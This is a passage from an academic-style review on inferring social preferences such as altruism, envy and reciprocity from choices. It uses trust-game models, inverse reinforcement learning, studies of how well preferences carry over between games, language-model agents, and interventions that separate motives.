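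### What foresight looks like after adding other motives

Estimating a player's horizon helps only if the model also includes the other things that could make her cautious or generous. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) found that the earlier model overestimated some groups' investments by about 30%, and it added two factors to that model.

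One factor that can mislead an observer is an investor's reluctance to risk her own money. If she values each point she keeps at 1.6 points, keeping 20 points is worth 32 to her, so she won't invest them even if she is certain of getting 30 back. An observer who ignores this reluctance might conclude that she expects the trustee to cheat her. The other is irritation. When a partner's move is worse than expected, an irritable player partly switches to a state with no guilt and no planning. A player who normally cares about fairness can then look selfish for a few rounds.

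Caution and irritation both improved the model's fit considerably. Without them, the model assigned a probability of about 27% to the option a typical investor chose, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. Adding caution raised this to about 38%, and adding irritation raised it to 43%.

The data came from 93 pairs, each with a healthy investor. In 55 of them, the trustee had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, a condition that often makes relationships unstable. Under the 2015 model, pairs with and without a diagnosed trustee differed in both the trustees' guilt and the investors' planning. In the expanded model, trustees with the disorder still had lower average guilt (0.32 against 0.49), although the evidence is weak even before correcting for multiple comparisons. The difference in investors' planning was no longer significant.

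Some of the apparent difference in foresight may therefore have been caution or anger. This is uncertain because the researchers also changed the range of planning horizons, allowed deeper reasoning and let choice precision vary between people, and any of these changes could have weakened the result. Still, the comparison shows that an estimate of how far ahead people plan can depend on which other motives the model includes. The same caveat applies to *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, which uses a model of this kind and reports that participants who had received an early childhood intervention planned further ahead as investors.

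### When the observer imagines the wrong partner

An agent's reasons for helping also depend on what she expects her partner to do. Suppose that Ben calls Ada over to lift a stockpot that neither of them can lift alone. Walking over costs her 1, and getting the pot moved is worth 4 to her. Let p be her estimate of the chance that Ben will do his part, and let w be the value she puts on answering his call for its own sake. With β = 1,

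log-odds of going = w + 4p − 1

If she goes 73% of the time, w = 2 − 4p, so the motive an observer infers from this behaviour depends on what the observer thinks she expects of Ben. An observer who assumes she is certain he will lift (p = 1) will infer that w = −2 and that she dislikes answering his calls. If the observer instead assumes she is certain he won't lift (p = 0), the inferred w is 2, and she seems devoted to him.

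Wu and colleagues tested a method called MIRL-ToM on a simulated rescue team made up of a medic and an explorer. The method gets its equivalent of p from its list of possible teammates. At first, the list for the medic contained only the medic's true goals. When they added a medic with opposite goals and one who acted at random, the method's estimate of the explorer's weight on answering calls for help rose from almost zero to more than double the true value. The estimated weight on evacuating victims, which requires both agents, fell sharply.

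The stockpot example suggests why. The prospect of an evacuation is enough to explain why the explorer answers calls if it can count on the medic. But when the medic's goals are uncertain, the method has to give more weight to answering calls for its own sake. Wu and colleagues don't propose this explanation, and it is probably incomplete. By the end of a run, the method had clearly identified the medic's true goals from the longer list, so any uncertainty would have mattered mainly near the start. Chance may also have contributed.

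The profiles caused problems even before the method began to estimate rewards. When the list contained a random teammate, one who cared only about the task and one who cared only about social goals, the medic looked task-oriented. The explorer, which the researchers had given both kinds of goal, fitted the task and social profiles about equally well. A list of pure types can't represent an agent with mixed motives, and uncertainty between two types doesn't show how the agent combines its motives.

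The mistake was easier to notice when the method assumed that each agent believed its teammate had the opposite goals. A medic with the opposite goals would never help evacuate anyone, and the explorer can't do it alone. The real team evacuated nearly three victims per run, so the method kept adjusting the explorer's rewards without being able to reproduce its behaviour. Some of the weights eventually appeared to settle, but only because the adjustments were getting smaller, so someone who looked only at the final weights could have thought the method had found the explorer's rewards.

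Wu and colleagues suggest adding the rewards learned in one round to the list of profiles for the next, and repeating until the results stop changing. This could introduce a profile that nobody had thought of. It could also preserve an early mistake, because a wrong estimate of the explorer's rewards would become one of the profiles the medic might attribute to it, and would then affect the estimate of the medic's rewards.

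### When a kind agent misjudges what others want

Ada can care about Ben and still give him things he doesn't want. Suppose she loves chillies and assumes that Ben does too. Passing him one makes her worse off by 1, and she thinks it makes him better off by 3. With λ = 2/3 and β = 1, her log-odds of passing it are 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1, so she does it 73% of the time. But Ben hates chillies, and each one makes him worse off by 3. An observer who assumes that she knows this will solve −3λ − 1 = 1 and infer that λ = −2/3, which reverses the sign of her concern for him but keeps its size.

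Ada can also look indifferent to Ben if she doesn't realise that he loves mushrooms. She will pass him one only 27% of the time, because she thinks she would lose something and he would gain nothing. If a mushroom is really worth 3 to Ben, and the observer assumes Ada knows this, the observer will infer that λ = 0.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, built artificial agents that judge others' welfare in this way. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards from its own experience, then applies that prediction to what happens to the others to estimate what it would have gained in their place. It puts these estimates into a standard social preference, such as wanting the others to do well or disliking inequality. The aim was to get agents to cooperate without access to one another's rewards, and this worked in three games.

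The agents can learn to estimate one another's rewards correctly if they all have the same tastes. Mohamed and colleagues also tested agents whose tastes differed. In a game called Clean Up, agents earn rewards by eating apples, but the apples stop growing if nobody cleans a river, which earns no reward. Two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 and the other three at 1. The first two therefore overestimate what an apple is worth to the other three, and those three underestimate what it is worth to the first two.

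An observer who doesn't know that agents are valuing gifts by their own tastes could badly misjudge how much each agent cares. Suppose two agents both give others' welfare a weight of λ = 0.5. The first values an apple at 2 and gives one to someone who values it at 1. The gift counts for 0.5 × 2 = 1 in the first agent's decision, so an observer who uses the recipient's value infers λ = 1. The second values an apple at 1 and gives one to someone who values it at 2. This gift counts for only 0.5, so the observer infers λ = 0.25, a quarter of the estimate for the first agent.

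Changing partners wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake. In the earlier example, a tidy kitchen was worth 2 to Ada, 6 to Ben and 3 to Cleo. If Ada has λ = ½ but assumes that everyone shares her tastes, she gives a tidy kitchen a total value of 2 + ½ × 2 = 3 with either partner. An observer who knows Ben's and Cleo's true values will see that this total is the same for both. The only explanation that fits is that Ada cares about neither colleague (λ = 0) and values tidiness itself at 3 rather than 2.

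The Clean Up experiment doesn't show that misplaced kindness did any harm. For each kind of social preference, agents that judged others by their own rewards shared the returns more evenly than agents that could see everyone's true rewards, and the worst-off member of their group did better. Agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others under either method. Mohamed and colleagues leave open whether judging others by oneself would mislead agents that would otherwise take such differences into account.

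A clearer example came from a test in which each agent could see only the area around itself. Some agents disliked inequality and predicted how well the others would soon do by imagining themselves in their positions. When agents could see the whole map, these predictions helped them recognise that an agent cleaning the river would soon have apples to eat. In the limited-view test, they reacted to inequalities that didn't exist, and cooperation collapsed. Removing the predictions partly restored cooperation. An observer who saw only the collapse might have concluded that the agents didn't care about fairness, even though their dislike of inequality had contributed to it.

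Misjudging a partner can also make people look exploitative. In the expanded model of the trust game, some trustees feel no guilt and deliberately take advantage of the investor. Others don't realise that investors can become irritated, so they keep too much and are unprepared when the investments dwindle. Hula and colleagues call both kinds of trustee "perilous", and classed 60% of trustees with borderline personality disorder and 29% of the others as such. Once they had separated perilous trustees from the rest, average investments and repayments no longer differed significantly between the diagnostic groups. Both lack of concern and failure to foresee anger had contributed to the breakdowns in trust, so attributing them all to selfishness would have misjudged some of these trustees.

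### Acting for the observer's benefit

So far, the observer has misjudged agents who weren't trying to mislead anyone. But people learn which behaviour others take as a sign of kindness, and can act that way when it benefits them.

The trust game gives a selfish trustee a good reason to act generously at first. A level-1 trustee knows that the investor is trying to work out how guilty he feels. A level-0 investor doesn't consider that he might be repaying her to influence what she thinks. He can return generous amounts in the early rounds, wait for her to invest more, and then keep the money. Hula and colleagues include "coaxing to exploitation" among their four basic patterns of play, where coaxing means returning more than a fair share. They write that in the expanded model, a partner with no guilt is likely to cooperate only for "Machiavellian reasons".

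A simulated game shows how hard it can be to recognise a motive from one act. The researchers made a trustee repay little in the second round, which irritated the investor. She invested less in the third round, and the trustee inferred that she was probably irritable. He then repaid more than she expected in the fourth round and took care not to irritate her again until the very end. He was protecting his future income, although his repayment in the fourth round could have looked like remorse. The researchers had set his α to 0.4, which they describe as mostly self-interested.

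An observer who suspects such behaviour can allow for it, but real helpers then become harder to recognise. In the earlier crate example, the observer began with a 20% chance that Ada was a helper, and seeing her clear one crate from Ben's path raised it to 60%. Suppose the observer also thinks that half of all indifferent cooks know they are being watched and imitate a helper perfectly. One crate then raises the chance only to 30%. Even if Ada is a helper, clearing more crates can never raise it above one third, because perfect imitators are twice as common as real helpers.

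Kind people can have reasons to hide their motives too. If Ada thinks Ben will leave her all the washing-up once he knows how much she likes him, she may help him less than she wants to. An observer who judges her concern for him only by how much she helps will underestimate it.

Reasoning one level deeper can expose some deceptions. A level-2 investor knows that a level-1 trustee is thinking about what she believes, so she can be more sceptical of his early repayments. But players in this model always assume that their partners reason one level less deeply than they do, so they will misjudge a partner who is equally sophisticated.

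The simulations show that a selfish trustee could imitate a guilty one for most of the game, but not how many people do so. They therefore don't prove that generosity in the trust game is usually feigned. Hula and colleagues note that many trustees still split the money evenly in the tenth round, when they can no longer gain anything from the investor.

### Do the tests show that theory-of-mind methods misunderstand rewards?

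Villin and Dimitrakakis describe two multi-agent inference methods and an application to driving, then cite theory-of-mind studies by Yoshida and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. They follow this with a broad claim about earlier work, saying they demonstrate that "such methods fail to learn a disentangled understanding of social preferences" and misunderstand agents' intrinsic rewards.

The experiments in Villin and Dimitrakakis's preprint don't test where theory-of-mind methods attribute the wrong motive. The rival methods in its simulated games were adversarial IRL, MAMQL and behaviour cloning. The appendices contain proofs, further tests of the preprint's own methods and a comparison of running times, but no theory-of-mind method. The rival methods' poor scores don't show whether theory-of-mind methods would misattribute motives, because the rival methods don't model what one agent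 believes about another's goals.

Those games also would not have fairly tested what theory-of-mind methods add. The simulated agents knew one another's intrinsic rewards and had already settled into an equilibrium, so none of them held a false belief that such a method could detect. Villin and Dimitrakakis explain that they need this assumption because agents would otherwise change their behaviour as they learned about each other. Their methods would therefore probably misread Ada's gift of chillies, while a theory-of-mind model that allowed her to be wrong about Ben's tastes might explain it.

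The two studies they cite also had other aims. Yoshida and colleagues were estimating depth of reasoning, so they didn't design their method to separate altruism from intrinsic reward. Chen and colleagues reported success with simulated agents, which is some evidence against the claim, although they didn't estimate a separate altruism level.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that without restrictions on intrinsic rewards, theory-of-mind methods can infer altruism from a single pair of agents no better than other methods can. This is because adding beliefs gives the observer more to infer from the same actions. The results for MIRL-ToM, which Villin and Dimitrakakis don't cite, also show that a theory-of-mind method can reproduce behaviour well and get a social motive badly wrong, though they cover only one method in one small simulated task. To test the broader claim, researchers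 would need to run several theory-of-mind methods on agents whose altruism levels and beliefs they had set, including some agents with false beliefs.

### What a richer model costs

A defender of theory-of-mind models could reply that each of these mistakes comes from an omission that researchers can fix. They can add a longer planning horizon, more kinds of partner, mistaken ideas about others' tastes, or an awareness of being watched. The trust game studies support this reply. Adding caution and irritation improved the model's fit to real players, even after a penalty for the extra parameters, and explained sudden drops in investment that the earlier model had mostly missed. In one game between two real players, the investor sent nothing in two rounds, each time after a poor repayment. The earlier model reproduced these drops in 11% and 13.5% of its simulations, and the expanded model in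 43% and 53%.

Each addition also gives the observer another way to explain the same act. An investor who sends nothing after a poor repayment may be angry, may have calmly concluded that the trustee is selfish, or may want to teach him to repay more next time. The 2015 model had 18 possible descriptions of an investor, combining three levels of guilt, three planning horizons and two depths of reasoning. The expanded model has 28,800, but each investor makes only ten choices. Hula and colleagues acknowledge that ten rounds are too few to justify a more detailed treatment of irritation.

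They report that the parameters are still broadly identifiable in games simulated from the model, but the simulated players can't have motives that the model leaves out. A real player might repay generously because she wants the experimenter to think well of her, and the model would have to attribute her generosity to guilt, planning or another of its parameters.

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by restricting the model again, for example by assuming that most people plan about equally far ahead. If that assumption is wrong, they will again mistake foresight for kindness. Comparing groups is safer than judging individuals, because random errors partly cancel out in an average. Ten choices per person may be enough to show that one group of trustees tends to feel less guilt than another, but too few to tell whether a particular trustee was being kind.

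## Does an inferred social preference hold in a new situation?

An observer can test an inferred altruism level in three ways. The easiest is to check whether it reproduces the behaviour it was fitted to. A harder test is to check whether it predicts what the person does elsewhere, such as in another game or with a richer partner. The hardest is to check whether each part of the reward function measures what it is named after, for example whether a number called "altruism" reflects concern for others rather than something else that produces the same choices. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's simulated kitchen, a method good at copying behaviour still produced rewards that misled an AI partner trying to help.

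### One person with two altruism levels

The linear model gives Ada a fixed weight λ on Ben's outcomes. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people care about inequality instead. If Ada earns x_A and Ben earns x_B, the outcome is worth this much to her:

x_A − a(x_B − x_A) when she is behind

x_A − b(x_A − x_B) when she is ahead

Economists often call the parameter a "envy" and b "guilt". The trust-game model of Hula and colleagues used only the guilt term. Suppose a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. When Ada is ahead, the formula simplifies to 0.6x_A + 0.4x_B, so a linear fit finds λ = 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. When she is behind, it becomes 1.8x_A − 0.8x_B, and the fit finds λ = −0.8/1.8 = −0.44. She looks altruistic when she is ahead and spiteful when she is behind, although her preferences are the same.

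Suppose that a favour costs Ada 1 and gives Ben 3, and that β = 1. If she is well ahead of him, helping is worth −0.6 + 1.2 = 0.6 to her, and she helps 65% of the time. If she is well behind, it is worth −1.8 − 2.4 = −4.2, and she helps 1.5% of the time. An observer who sees both situations equally often and pools them will find that she helps 33% of the time, and will infer that λ is about 0.1. That estimate reproduces her overall rate of helping, but it is badly wrong on every evening, because it predicts 33% whether she is ahead or behind. It also predicts that a pay rise for Ada would not change how often she helps.

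Changing partners could make this worse. If Ada earns less than Ben but more than Cleo, she will resent Ben's gains and welcome Cleo's, as if she personally favoured Cleo.

### The same choices under different names

A richer model with separate weights for Ada's own payoff, Ben's payoff, envy and guilt would predict her choices correctly, but it wouldn't settle what to call her.

| Description of Ada | Weight on her own payoff | Weight on Ben's payoff | Envy | Guilt |
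|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested, dislikes inequality | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Altruistic and envious | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Spiteful and guilty | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |

All three rows reduce to 0.6x_A + 0.4x_B when she is ahead and 1.8x_A − 0.8x_B when she is behind. They assign the same utility to every possible division of money, so no amount of data on choices between divisions could distinguish them.

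*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) fitted a seven-parameter model to people's choices of payoffs for themselves and others. A third of the choosers had a negative altruism parameter, which the paper interprets as sadistic or spiteful. But the model also includes self-interest, envy and guilt. If those terms enter as they do in the table, a negative weight on the other person's payoff isn't enough to show spite, since Ada in the last row would still give up some of her own payoff to help Ben whenever she was ahead. The model also allows for nonlinear sensitivity to payoffs, which may help to separate the parameters, though the sign of the altruism parameter would then depend on getting that curve right.

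### Total welfare and reciprocity

Inequity aversion is only one alternative to a fixed λ. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), Charness and Rabin report that people cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially those of the worst-off, than about reducing differences between them. In their model, Ada maximises (1 − w)x_A + w x_B. The weight w depends on whether she is ahead of or behind Ben, and it drops if Ben has misbehaved.

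Both theories can explain why Ada is generous when she is ahead, so to tell them apart, an observer needs to see what she does when she is behind. Suppose she can then give Ben 3 more at no cost to herself. With an envy of 0.8, this is worth −2.4 to her, and she does it only 8% of the time. If she instead cares about total welfare, w is still positive, and she does it more than half the time.

The drop in w when Ben misbehaves is a form of *reciprocity*, in which people answer kindness with kindness and hostility with hostility. *Why social preferences matter* stresses that reciprocity isn't driven by expected benefits, so it differs from returning favours in a repeated game and can persist in an anonymous last round. In David Levine's 1998 model, an altruist's kindness to Ben depends on what sort of person he seems to be, and she stays kind unless she sees signs that he isn't altruistic.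 An observer measuring her concern for Ben would then also have to know how altruistic she thinks he is.

Unkind acts usually leave their target with less than the other person, so envy and reciprocity are easy to confuse. Fehr and Schmidt accept that their two weights may partly reflect a concern about intentions. This doesn't make predictions worse as long as unfairness and unkindness occur together. But if a computer picked the unequal split, a responder who cares only about intentions would have nothing to punish, and the fitted envy weight would wrongly predict refusals.

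### Do people's preferences carry over to other games?

In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had the same people play four games once each, without learning any results until the end. They analysed 61 students, none of them economists. To measure envy, they asked which offers out of £20 each person would refuse in an ultimatum game. To measure guilt, they asked how much each person would give up to replace a £20–£0 split in their own favour with an equal one. Ada, from the example, would refuse offers of £6 or less, and would give up the £20 if both players could have £12.

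Blanco and colleagues then used these weights to predict the other decisions. Two were in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. Another was how much to pay into a shared fund that returned 70p to each player for every pound paid in.

| Decision | Number predicted | Number who did it | Among those predicted to | Among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
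| Pay nothing into the fund | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Cooperate as second mover with a cooperator | 41 | 23 | 19 of 41 | 4 of 20 |

In the first three rows, the model predicts the totals roughly correctly but is wrong about individuals. A researcher who had measured inequity aversion in one group and cooperation in another would have counted all three as successes. In the last row, far fewer people cooperated than the model predicted, but those with more guilt were more likely to cooperate.

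Mistaken expectations can't explain all the failures, because the model predicts that people with little guilt will pay nothing into the fund whatever they expect from the other player, and 13 of the 20 such people paid something. The behaviour wasn't random either. Cooperation as a second mover correlated with ultimatum offers (0.49) and with payments into the fund (0.41), and 20 of the 61 people were either cooperative or uncooperative throughout. Something about these people carried over between games, but it wasn't the inequity aversion that Blanco and colleagues had measured. They suggest that reciprocity, and the expectation of it, mattered more in the games where players could affect each other. With 61 people and one choice per decision, the study could also have missed a modest link between the games.

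Blanco and colleagues also fitted a single pair of weights to everyone's choices, and got 0.91 for envy and 0.38 for guilt. These weights are close to those in the example, and they fit the choices significantly better than pure selfishness. But envy and guilt were almost uncorrelated across individuals, so few people may have both weights near these values.

*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) reports more encouraging results from 174 Swiss university students. Each student repeatedly chose between two divisions of money, sometimes after another player had been kind or unkind. Bruhin and colleagues used a statistical model that groups people by their choices, without deciding in advance which types of people exist, and three groups described the students best. A person's altruism level, λ, is what they would pay to give another person a dollar, so we can state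 the results in terms of λ.

| Type | Share of students | λ when ahead | λ when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong altruists | about 40% | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Moderate altruists | about 50% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | about 0 | −0.78 |

No purely selfish group emerged. Cabral and colleagues did find that most of their participants were strictly selfish, but their test could easily have missed concern for others as weak as the moderate altruists'. Most people's concern for others depended more on who was ahead than on whether the other player had been kind. An average student who was ahead would pay 33 cents to give the other player a dollar, and at most 50 cents if that player had been kind.

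Bruhin and colleagues report that the three types, and people's membership of them, were stable over time. They then predicted how the same students would behave in ten trust games, where they decided whether to repay another player's trust, and in two games where they could reward or punish what another player had done. Predictions based on someone's type were substantially better than those based on demographic and personality measures. They were almost as good as predictions based on a separate estimate for each person, even though the types needed only 12 numbers rather than 640. The prediction that students who were averse to being behind would never repay trust clearly failed, because they did repay it when it wasn't too expensive.

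The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bruhin and colleagues used many choices per person, included reciprocity in the model, and predicted games in which the student responded to a known move. The one decision that Blanco and colleagues could predict for individuals was also a response to a known move. So there is decent evidence that people's social preferences carry over between situations where they respond to known moves, but much weaker evidence for situations where they have to act on what they expect from others, which include most interactions in a shared kitchen.

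The three types may also be specific to students. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study by Kerschbamer and Müller of 3,500 people in Germany. About two thirds of them disliked both being ahead and being behind, a pattern that none of the three student types showed.

### How accurate does the decision model have to be?

An inferred preference can also fail in a new situation because the observer was slightly wrong about how the person decides. Suppose that Ada doesn't care about Ben, and that doing him a favour lowers her utility by 1 now but brings her clean pans worth 5 fifty steps later. If her discount factor is 0.99, the pans are worth 5 × 0.99^50 = 3.03 to her when she decides, so her log-odds of helping are about 2 and she helps 88% of the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 will value the pans at only 0.38. If the favour is worth 3 to Ben, the observer can explain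 how often Ada helps only by inferring that she puts a weight of λ = 0.88 on his utility, and so mistakes her for one of the strong altruists.

Skalse and Abate, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), study mathematically how wrong modelling assumptions, including a wrong discount factor, affect the inferred reward. They conclude that even mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in that reward.

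Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also find that small, carefully chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they identify conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. The main condition is roughly that the fit to the behaviour gets steadily and noticeably worse as the reward moves away from the best estimate, so that different rewards predict clearly different behaviour. They check their results with simulated and human data.

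Suppose habit adds 0.3 to Ada's log-odds of helping Ben, and the observer's model omits it. If the favour gives Ben 3, the observer attributes the extra 0.3 to the term 3λ and overestimates λ by 0.1. If the favour gives him only 0.03, the overestimate is 10. In the second case, Ada's choices barely depend on how much she cares about Ben, so almost any error in the model can distort the estimate badly.

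The guarantee also doesn't help the observer who assumed the wrong discount factor. With an error of just 0.04, the observer's model would predict that Ada helps 35% of the time instead of 88%, even with the true reward function. The size of an error should be judged by how much it changes the predicted behaviour, and when rewards are far in the future, a small change in the discount factor can have a large effect.

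Knowing how a person departs from rationality may matter more than knowing by how much. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared methods that knew how a simulated person departed from rationality with methods that assumed the standard noisy choice rule. Using the noisy rule for everyone made the inferences much worse, for example when a driver's planning was short-sighted. In many cases, a model with the right type of irrationality but the wrong parameters did much better than the noisy rule. This should help an observer who knows that Ada plans ahead but isn't sure how far, although the clean pans example shows that knowing the type won't always be enough.

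### Drivers

With real drivers, researchers can usually only check predictions. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) added *social value orientation*, the trait that the ring measure assesses, to a self-driving car's model of human drivers, which reduced errors in predicting their paths by 25%. Psychologists express this trait as an angle. Someone at 0° cares only about their own outcome and someone at 45° weighs both outcomes equally, so λ is the tangent of the angle.

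That is a useful gain for a car that has to merge or turn across traffic, but it is only weak evidence that the angle measures drivers' concern for one another. Tian and colleagues later predicted merges well by estimating drivers' depth of reasoning, without measuring concern for others. The two approaches weren't compared directly, and both could be partly right. A driver who yields may be considerate, or may just have worked out that the other car won't stop. A planner that only has to predict whether a car will yield can use either explanation, unless the two make different predictions about that driver.

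### Language-model agents

Language models are easier than people to test in a second game, because researchers can run the same model through thousands of games and erase its memory between them. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fitted one reward function to three open models from the Gemma, Muse and Qwen families. The function has weights for money, inequality and the environment, and an altruism parameter for the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's payoff. They estimated these parameters together with several ways of deciding imperfectly, such as looking only one step ahead, repeating the last action or choosing at random.

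The three models first faced 15 sets of one-off choices, most of them adapted from established tests of people's preferences. Without instructions about what to value, all three gave about equal weight to their own money and the other player's, which corresponds to λ = 1. They then played three games of up to five rounds, in which they could pay into a shared fund, help to prevent a collective loss, or draw on a shared resource. The altruism estimate was close to zero in every game.

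Wrong guesses about the partner don't explain the gap between the models' one-off choices and their play over several rounds, because the partner was a script whose rule the models had read. Poor planning doesn't fully explain it either, because the models also kept more for themselves in the final round than their one-off choices predicted. The models may have learned from their training data how a fair-minded person answers familiar questions about dividing money. Abels and colleagues don't test this, but they note that researchers have validated such tests only on people.

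Preferences estimated in one game did better. Abels and colleagues used a model fitted in one game, without adjusting it, to predict choices in another. It was usually at least as accurate as a benchmark that was given the language model's instructions and assumed the language model followed them perfectly. That benchmark is fairly easy to beat because it allows for almost no mistakes. The fitted model also includes habits such as repeating the last action, so some of its accuracy may come from those habits rather than from the language model's preferences.

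The instructions that Abels and colleagues gave the models provide a partial check on whether the altruism parameter measures altruism. The average estimate in the games was 0.05 when the models were told to care only about their own payoff, and 0.93 when they were told to care only about their partner's. Intermediate instructions were harder to recover. Some estimates also depended on the game. Models told to care only about the environment got an environmental weight of 0.88 in the shared-fund game and 0.99 in the collective-loss game, but 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in that game, or the reward function may have suited it less well.

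*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) fitted a model to decisions made by pairs to estimate the weight placed on the partner's outcome. The average weight was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents based on the Llama 3.3 language model. The agents had personas with different attitudes to risk, and their average weight ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 depending on which personas were paired. Either the agents' concern for a partner depended on the pairing, or the weight partly reflected their attitude to risk. In both cases, 0.21 is a poor guide to what one of these agents would do with a new partner.

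Small changes in presentation can also matter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) studied how twelve language models choose between investments. The models ranked the options fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences changed when the researchers changed an option's place in the list or added a clearly inferior one. These choices were about risk, but the same weakness would be a serious problem for measuring altruism. An altruism level compares the strength of two preferences, so it can change even when an agent's ranking of the options stays the same.

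## Which observations or interventions would reveal the motive?

An observer doesn't have to wait for a new situation to expose a wrong motive. They can create situations in which the likely motives lead to different behaviour. Suppose again that helping costs Ada 1 and gives Ben b = 3, and that β = 1. Her log-odds of helping are then

bλ − 1 + F + R + M

F is the return favour she expects from Ben, R is what she expects to gain from other people who hear that she helped, and M is anything she mistakenly thinks she gains by helping. An altruist with λ = 2/3 has log-odds of 1, so she helps 73% of the time. So does a selfish reciprocator with F = 2, a reputation seeker with R = 2 or a confused cook with M = 2, if the other terms are 0.

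The observer can now make one of four changes:

- Play becomes anonymous. Ada and Ben work under code names, so he can still return her favours, but nobody else learns what she did.
- The observer announces the last round. Ada and Ben won't meet again, but other people will still hear what she did.
- A machine takes Ben's place. It returns favours as he did but gains nothing from her help, and nobody thinks better of her for helping it.
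- Ben's benefit doubles to 6, while Ada's cost stays at 1.

| Cook | Anonymous play | Last round | Machine partner | Larger benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 73% | 73% | 27% | 95% |
| Selfish reciprocator | 73% | 27% | 73% | 73% to 95% |
| Reputation seeker | 27% | 73% | 27% | 73% to 95% |
| Confused cook | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Anonymity separates the reputation seeker from the other three cooks, and the last round separates the reciprocator from the others. The machine splits the cooks into pairs, because the altruist and the reputation seeker mostly stop helping while the reciprocator and the confused cook carry on. Any two of these changes still leave two cooks indistinguishable. Anonymity and a last round don't separate the altruist from the confused cook, anonymity and a machine don't separate the reciprocator from the confused cook, and a last round and a machine don't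 separate the altruist from the reputation seeker. With all three changes, each cook shows a different pattern of helping.

Raising Ben's benefit to test Ada's concern for him can mislead if there are future rounds. If Ben repays big favours more generously, doubling his benefit might double F, and the reciprocator would then help 95% of the time, just like the altruist. The test works better in an anonymous last round, where F and R are both 0. Both strategists would then help 27% of the time whatever Ben gained, the confused cook would stay at 73%, and only the altruist would respond to the larger benefit.

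The results depend on the details of each change. If Ben couldn't tell who had helped him either, anonymity would stop the reciprocator as well as the reputation seeker. A machine that never returned favours would also stop the reciprocator. A cook who enjoys passing onions would behave like the confused cook in every column, so M covers more than confusion.

These tests need fairly little data if the cooks are as distinct as in the table. To reach odds of 100 to 1 that Ada is the altruist rather than the reciprocator, an observer would need about ten last-round choices on average. Distinguishing her from the confused cook at the same odds, using the larger benefit, would take about 27 choices. But real people probably have mixed motives. A cook with λ = 1/3 and F = 1 also starts at 73%, but would help 50% of the time in the last round. Her log-odds of helping would fall from 1 to 0, and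 that drop correctly measures F as 1. The changes in log-odds are therefore more useful for measuring each motive than for sorting people into types.

### Why watching one pair of policies can fail

The table compares motives that the observer thought of in advance. Bergerault and colleagues ask more generally how one player can learn about another's rewards by changing its own policy. In their games, a leader commits to a policy, and a follower sees it and responds according to the noisy choice rule. The leader only needs an estimate of the follower's rewards that is good enough to plan with. Bergerault and colleagues judge the estimate by comparing what the leader earns when planning with it to what the leader could have earned knowing the true rewards. They call this standard *strategic identifiability*.

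In the earlier pan-washing example, Ben washed Ada's pans on a random half of evenings, and her behaviour couldn't show whether she liked to help only if he did his share or preferred to help when he fell behind. If Ben is the leader and wants as much help as possible, he should always wash her pans if she has the first motive and never if she has the second, so he doesn't know whether to wash more or less often.

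Bergerault and colleagues prove that this can happen with any fixed policy the leader uses, by constructing two followers who respond to it identically but with whom the leader should use opposite policies. In their example with β = 1, the leader wants the follower to choose a particular action. Even with unlimited data, no method that uses only the fixed policy can guarantee, with a probability above one half, that the leader will get that action at a rate within about 8 percentage points of the best achievable.

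The difficulty is that a single policy gives the observer too few equations, one fewer than the follower has actions. Ada has two actions, so washing half the time gives Ben one equation for two unknown rewards, what she gains by helping when he washes and what she gains by helping when he doesn't. If he also tried washing every evening, her response would give him a second equation, and he could solve for both.

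Some ambiguities don't matter by this standard. Ben doesn't need to find out whether Ada is an altruist or confused if he only wants to know how much help he'll get under the present arrangement, but he does need to find out if he plans to put a machine in his place.

### Choosing the next policy to try

To choose informative policies, Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the leader knows the follower's precision. Their algorithm then learns the weights:

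1. Try a spread of policies worked out in advance, as a warm-up.
2. Find the weights that make the follower's responses so far most likely.
3. Use those weights to calculate which policy's response would tell the leader most about what remains uncertain.
4. Commit to that policy, observe one response, and return to step 2.

The third step uses *Fisher information*, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. When the follower has two actions and takes one with probability p, this information is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 if the two actions are equally likely but only about 0.02 if the follower takes one action 98% of the time. The algorithm also favours policies that help the leader learn what it doesn't yet know. After many half-and-half evenings, Ben has a good estimate of the sum of Ada's two rewards but no idea of the difference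 between them, so he would learn most from washing nearly always or nearly never.

After the warm-up and K further interactions, the leader's loss is at most proportional to K^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many interactions roughly halve this upper bound. Bergerault and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games, even if it chooses its policies adaptively. How the loss depends on the number of features is less settled, because their upper bound grows in proportion to that number while their lower bound grows only with its square root.

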